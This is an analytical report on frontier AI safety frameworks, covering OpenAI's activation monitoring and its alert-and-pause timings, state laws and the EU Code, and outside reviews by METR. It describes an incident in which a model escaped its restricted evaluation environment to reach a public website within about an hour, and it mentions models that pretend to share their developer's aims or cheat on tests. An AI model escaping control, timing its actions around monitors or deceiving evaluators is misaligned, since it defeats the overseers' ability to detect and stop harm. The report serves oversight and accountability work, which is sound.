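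Monitoring changed the most. It used to cover high-risk internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning. For models at least as capable as Sol, it now covers all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools. Classifiers check the model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

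The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arises. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore continue for up to an hour after the first sign of trouble. In the contest, the long-running model took about an hour to get from its restricted environment to a public website. The new system might have stopped it if the first sign came early enough, but with little time to spare. A safety case that relied on this monitoring system would have to compare the system's response time with the time a model needs to do harm, and repeat the comparison for each more capable model.

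It is unclear whether OpenAI adhered to its Preparedness Framework in its handling of Astra. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has worked out sufficient safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. It kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until it could move them to more secure environments, but others that met the new standards went ahead. This is consistent with the rule if the new standards were the safeguards that the framework had left unspecified, or if a possible critical capability was not enough to trigger the halt. Otherwise, it is hard to reconcile with the rule. Because the framework never specified the safeguards, outsiders have no fixed standard for judging adherence, and OpenAI effectively decided what adherence meant while it was dealing with Astra.

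The planned new version of the framework should bring safeguards together across training and deployment and take more account of the environments in which models operate. That would close the gap in coverage that the Hugging Face attack suggests. But to show that the required safeguards are strong enough, OpenAI would need evidence beyond the fact that it has learned from one incident.

### What a handful of cases can establish

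If OpenAI's records showed that staff had followed every applicable rule before the July attack, that one case would disprove the claim that adherence to the framework always prevents serious incidents. J would still hold under the framework's own definition of severe harm, but it would have less support, because a model that escapes from a test has completed one of the steps towards a much worse outcome.

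The cases cannot show how much adherence helps. Suppose staff follow the rules in 95 of every 100 evaluations, and incidents occur in one in 1,000 evaluations when they follow the rules and one in 100 when they don't. Following the rules then makes an incident ten times less likely, but about two thirds of incidents still come from evaluations in which staff followed them, because there are so many more of those evaluations. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to know how many evaluations ended without an incident and whether staff followed the rules in them, and companies do not routinely publish this.

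A year without a disaster is far too short a record to confirm the judgement that catastrophic risk is low. METR's agreement with Anthropic's judgement is better evidence, because METR looked at how the models behave and how the company uses them. But its two reviews concern the same company and the same risk report, so they are not independent confirmations.

The sample is also skewed towards companies that disclose their problems, so counting published incidents would penalise the companies that publish most. Anthropic gave METR access and reported its own classifier gap, and OpenAI described failures that outsiders might never have discovered. If no similar problems are known at another developer, its models may be safer, or it may have looked less carefully.

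Developers could make future cases much more informative by keeping one additional record. Before each major test, training run or internal release, staff would write down which provisions of the framework apply, how they have met them, and what they expect the model to be unable to do. After an incident, a reviewer could then tell a broken rule from an inadequate one without reconstructing the company's reasoning months later.

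## What laws and outside reviewers check

Outsiders can check whether a developer broke its own rules only if they may read its records. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety frameworks of large developers, and from 2028 Illinois will also require those developers to hire an auditor. All three states mainly check whether developers follow their frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further and calls for written reasons why the risk from a particular model is acceptable.

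### Three state laws

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires a developer with yearly revenue above $500 million to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for its most advanced models (text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). If the developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the developer's yearly revenue.

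The law uses the word "adequacy" only in a list of topics that a framework must cover. The framework has to describe how the developer approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer could meet this requirement by accurately describing a weak review.

A company can follow every rule in its framework and still release a dangerous model if it sets its threshold for biological weapons far too high. Another company that sets a low threshold but forgets a test it promised breaks its duty to comply, even if its model turns out to be harmless. The penalty also gives companies a reason to replace specific promises, such as testing every month, with statements they can't break, such as that they "may" consult experts. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new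 version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

Two other provisions cover more than adherence. California bans any "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk", so a company that calls its risk low could be liable if the claim is wrong, unless it spoke in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The state also protects certain employees who report "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. This protection applies even if the company has followed its framework, so it is one of the few legal channels for a complaint that the framework itself is inadequate.

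New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and neither New York nor California requires an independent audit. Both states require developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess "the potential for catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations". Effectiveness bears on premise J, that any system meeting the framework's conditions poses acceptable risk. But Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment", because each company decides what the outsiders will do. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes both acts as laws about assessing and disclosing how a company manages risk.

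Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The version that the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, calls for a yearly "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", which include the duty to follow the published framework. The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer "has substantially complied";
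- any material deviations, with the reasons for them and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge and given them enough power.

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes the enacted law's audit as a check on compliance and internal controls. The auditor does not have to say whether the thresholds are low enough, so a company with a poor framework could receive a clean report every year.

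Checking compliance could still mean examining a company's claim that its risk is low, because the requirements include a ban, like California's, on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A framework may also promise an outcome, such as deploying only models with acceptable risk. A thorough auditor would then want to know why the company considered the risk acceptable, while a cautious one would confirm only that the right committee made the decision. Either approach could fit the words "substantially complied", and no audit has yet tested which reading will prevail.

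Under the Senate's text, the developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make payment depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. Auditors can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require them to read these on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

### Reasons for accepting a risk: the EU's Code of Practice

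The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. The Code's safety and security chapter calls for a framework, criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and a report on each model that gives the company's reasons for going ahead with it.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet these demands. In it, the company commits to documenting "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". ("Systemic" is the EU's term for large-scale risks, and OpenAI uses it for California's catastrophic risks as well.) The justification includes reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it may stop being valid. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training or a serious incident,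 has materially undermined the justification, the company reassesses the risk and updates the model report as appropriate.

This goes beyond adherence, because the company has to defend the conclusion that this model's risk is acceptable, as it would in a safety case. The four components of a safety case that Buhl and colleagues describe all have a counterpart:

| Component of a safety case | Counterpart in OpenAI's document | What the document leaves open |
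|---|---|---|
| Scope | A report on one model, with safeguards suited to how OpenAI releases it | Which changes in users or access would require a new argument |
| Objectives | A decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The level of risk that counts as acceptable |
| Arguments | A written justification | Whether the justification must set out each step, so that a reviewer can find the weak one |
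| Evidence | Test results, expert red-teaming, outside research and monitoring | How much risk a given test score implies |

The missing objective is the most serious gap. OpenAI says it considers the scale and probability of harm and leaves a safety margin, but the document gives no limit from which to measure that margin. A reviewer could find the justification well argued and still be unable to tell whether the accepted risk is one in a million a year or one in a hundred.

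OpenAI describes its approach to the risk of harmful manipulation (of an election, for example) as exploratory, and expects to control the risk mainly by monitoring models after release. But it has to justify accepting the risk before release, so much of its argument has to rest on a forecast of how well the monitoring will work.

OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. One reason it accepts for not updating a report is that the model's abilities have not materially changed. This excuses the company from updating when *d* in the formula *N* × *p* × *d* stays the same, even if *N* has grown tenfold. The separate rule about an undermined justification might cover such a change, but only if someone at OpenAI notices it and considers it important.

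The EU's pair of documents resembles a framework plus a safety case more in content than in rigour. A signatory has to report its reasons to the EU's AI Office, which can then question them. The strictness of the adequacy test will depend on whether the office accepts a general assurance or asks for the missing steps in the reasoning.

### What OpenAI's legal framework covers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May 2026, is the company's official framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. It covers models that OpenAI has released outside the company. For internal use, it covers only the risk that a model will get around the controls on it, and only "in some cases". On its face, this is narrower than SB 53's list of topics, which includes catastrophic risk from internal use in general.

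The limit matters because the Hugging Face attack came from an internal evaluation, and OpenAI does not say whether such evaluations count as internal deployment.

Having two frameworks also complicates adherence. OpenAI said at publication that the new framework adapts parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties, while the older one includes practices that go beyond the law. The new framework omits the older rule that halts development of Critical models, and it allows development to continue when OpenAI judges the remaining risk acceptable. So if OpenAI broke the older rule in its handling of Astra, it would not necessarily have broken its legal duty to follow its framework, though a misleading public statement about this could still breach SB 53.

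The legal framework's thresholds also don't match the harms it covers. It sets a much lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, giving more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as its example, while the Preparedness Framework is concerned with thousands of deaths. Yet its second and third tiers for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons closely match the older High and Critical levels. Attackers could cause smaller disasters with less help, so a threshold low enough to prevent the larger ones may be too high to prevent these. OpenAI could argue that the same abilities lead to both, but it can't assume this.

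OpenAI reviews its framework at least once a year. It considers whether the framework is adequate and, for the EU, drafts a plan to correct any failure to follow it. The review covers both adherence and adequacy, but OpenAI conducts it itself.

### What a compliance review can establish

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish compliance reviews, which test whether a company adheres to its framework, from adequacy reviews, which test whether the framework and the way the company carries it out are good enough. They study compliance reviews and recommend them partly because employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit and sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from their managers.

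How much a review establishes depends on what the reviewers examine. Homewood and colleagues sort the information reviewers could use into four groups: how the company says it is organised, its internal procedures, how staff carry them out, and technical information about its models and infrastructure. In the most minimal review they describe, an accounting firm consults only the first group, and the company announces only that a review has taken place. That would confirm little more than that rules exist and that people are responsible for them. Reviewers who also checked the procedures could still have missed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's screening unless they tested the running system.

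Reviewers can also miss rare breaches if they check only a random sample. Suppose staff broke a rule in 10 of the 200 training runs it applied to. A reviewer who checks 20 runs at random has a 66% chance of finding at least one breach. If staff broke the rule in only two runs, the chance is 19%. One breach may be enough to cause an accident, so reviewers should make sure their sample includes the riskiest runs.

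Some commitments are too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, which Anthropic satisfies whether or not it asks anyone. Homewood and colleagues would replace such clauses with conditions, such as requiring the company to consult experts whenever a score comes within a certain distance of the threshold. Until vague clauses are replaced, a reviewer should say openly which commitments could not be assessed.

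Reviewers can also reach the wrong conclusion because of pressure or self-interest rather than weak evidence. An auditor may be lenient to keep a large client, particularly one that also buys other services from it. Illinois would bar developers from paying more for a favourable report, but the Senate's text would still let them choose a different auditor the following year. Employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation or stand to gain from the launch.

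No single kind of firm is well suited to reviewing compliance with safety frameworks. In the comparison by Homewood and colleagues, the large accounting firms have long experience of compliance reviews but little knowledge of advanced AI. Specialist evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research know advanced AI well but have little experience of compliance reviews. A joint team could combine these strengths, but it would cost more and make it less clear who is responsible for a mistake.

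### What a judgement of adequacy needs

To judge whether a safety framework is adequate, reviewers have to question its thresholds, its tests and the reasoning that connects them to an acceptable level of risk. METR's reviews of Anthropic come closer to this than a compliance review does. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether the report contained enough information and whether its analysis was rigorous.

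Anthropic has listed four things that such evaluators need, which Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* sets out:

- **Expertise.** They must understand how tests can go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.
- **Independence.** They should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.
- **Access.** They need to see how the company trains its models and what safeguards it uses.
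- **Freedom to publish.** They must be able to report what they find.

#### Access

METR used to work mostly from what Anthropic gave it. For its 2025 pilot review, it received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). An outsider working this way can find a flaw in the company's reasoning but may miss a problem that nobody at the company has written down. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's report relied heavily on private evidence, some of which METR had seen through other projects. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

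On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to Clubic, Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies could leak its designs, though Anthropic says it generally tries to share architecture after internal approval when the stakes are high enough.

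These limits need not undermine every assessment. Evaluators don't need to know a model's architecture to measure how often it cheats on a test. But if a new design made the model's reasoning harder to monitor, the architecture would be part of the evidence, and METR could examine it only if Anthropic agreed to make an exception.

Companies have reason to be careful about what they let reviewers access. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who spotted a faulty setting during a security compliance review and later used it to get into cloud storage belonging to the bank Capital One. They suggest logging which files reviewers open and giving each reviewer access only to what the task requires. Anthropic keeps the embedded team's work separate from METR colleagues on other projects.

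#### Publication and redaction

The terms for publication vary with Anthropic's three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may dispute in public | – |
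| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Under the new terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can only remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. For the August risk report, Anthropic could veto METR's whole review of the misalignment section.

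As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to the Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. But it reserves the right to approve reports from new partners. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in the August risk report, therefore needs permission to publish, and an unfavourable finding in that area could matter a great deal. OpenAI says it does not seek approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

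Even when evaluators have the right to publish their conclusions, readers must rely on their judgment if the evidence is secret, as much of it was in METR's November study of research speed at Anthropic. Evaluators can at least tell readers how much the redactions matter. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where it said otherwise, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions. Any review that supports a safety case should include at least a statement of this kind.

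Formal rights also do not remove the pressure on an evaluator who hopes to be invited back. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack, a planned two-day visit to OpenAI became six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

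### Who should judge adequacy

The developer has the best information and can act on it immediately. OpenAI's yearly assessment of its own framework could catch an outdated test or a missing hazard months before an outsider would. But self-assessment also lets the company that profits from the release decide how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders cannot tell whether its assessment is honest.

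A paid auditor can bring more staff to the task. In September, Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, as an embedded evaluator. The two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic pays for the work but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). Accenture also earns money from helping clients adopt AI, so it may have an interest in the technology's reputation even if no single payment depends on a favourable result.

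METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest by taking no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it access and free use of their models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* says its money comes from individual donors, charitable foundations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. METR still works at Anthropic by invitation, and its team is small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, argues that six people cannot audit such a company and will struggle to keep up with its internal documents. His objection is strongest for adherence, because a team may have to check thousands of actions. A few experts can do more to assess adequacy, since one unsupported step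 may undermine an argument.

More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for evaluators to control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. The White House Accord that AI companies signed in September makes independent evaluation one of four safety measures but does not specify how it should work. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, warns that without common standards, the companies can use their control over access to influence what evaluators report.

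That is the main argument for giving the job to a regulator. Tom's Hardware reports that some critics see the same conflicts of interest in private AI auditing as in accounting, and want states to regulate instead. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike METR, bank examiners answer to a public authority and keep their access even if the bank dislikes their conclusions. But a regulator may lack the expertise to find the flaw in an argument about a new model, which was also one of Leveson's objections to safety cases.

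A regulator could guarantee access, arrange funding that no developer controls and leave the technical assessment to specialists. Illinois has already set up much of this system and could in principle extend the auditor's task from judging compliance to judging adequacy. An auditor can judge compliance against the framework, but judging adequacy would require a stated limit on acceptable risk, which none of the three states has set.
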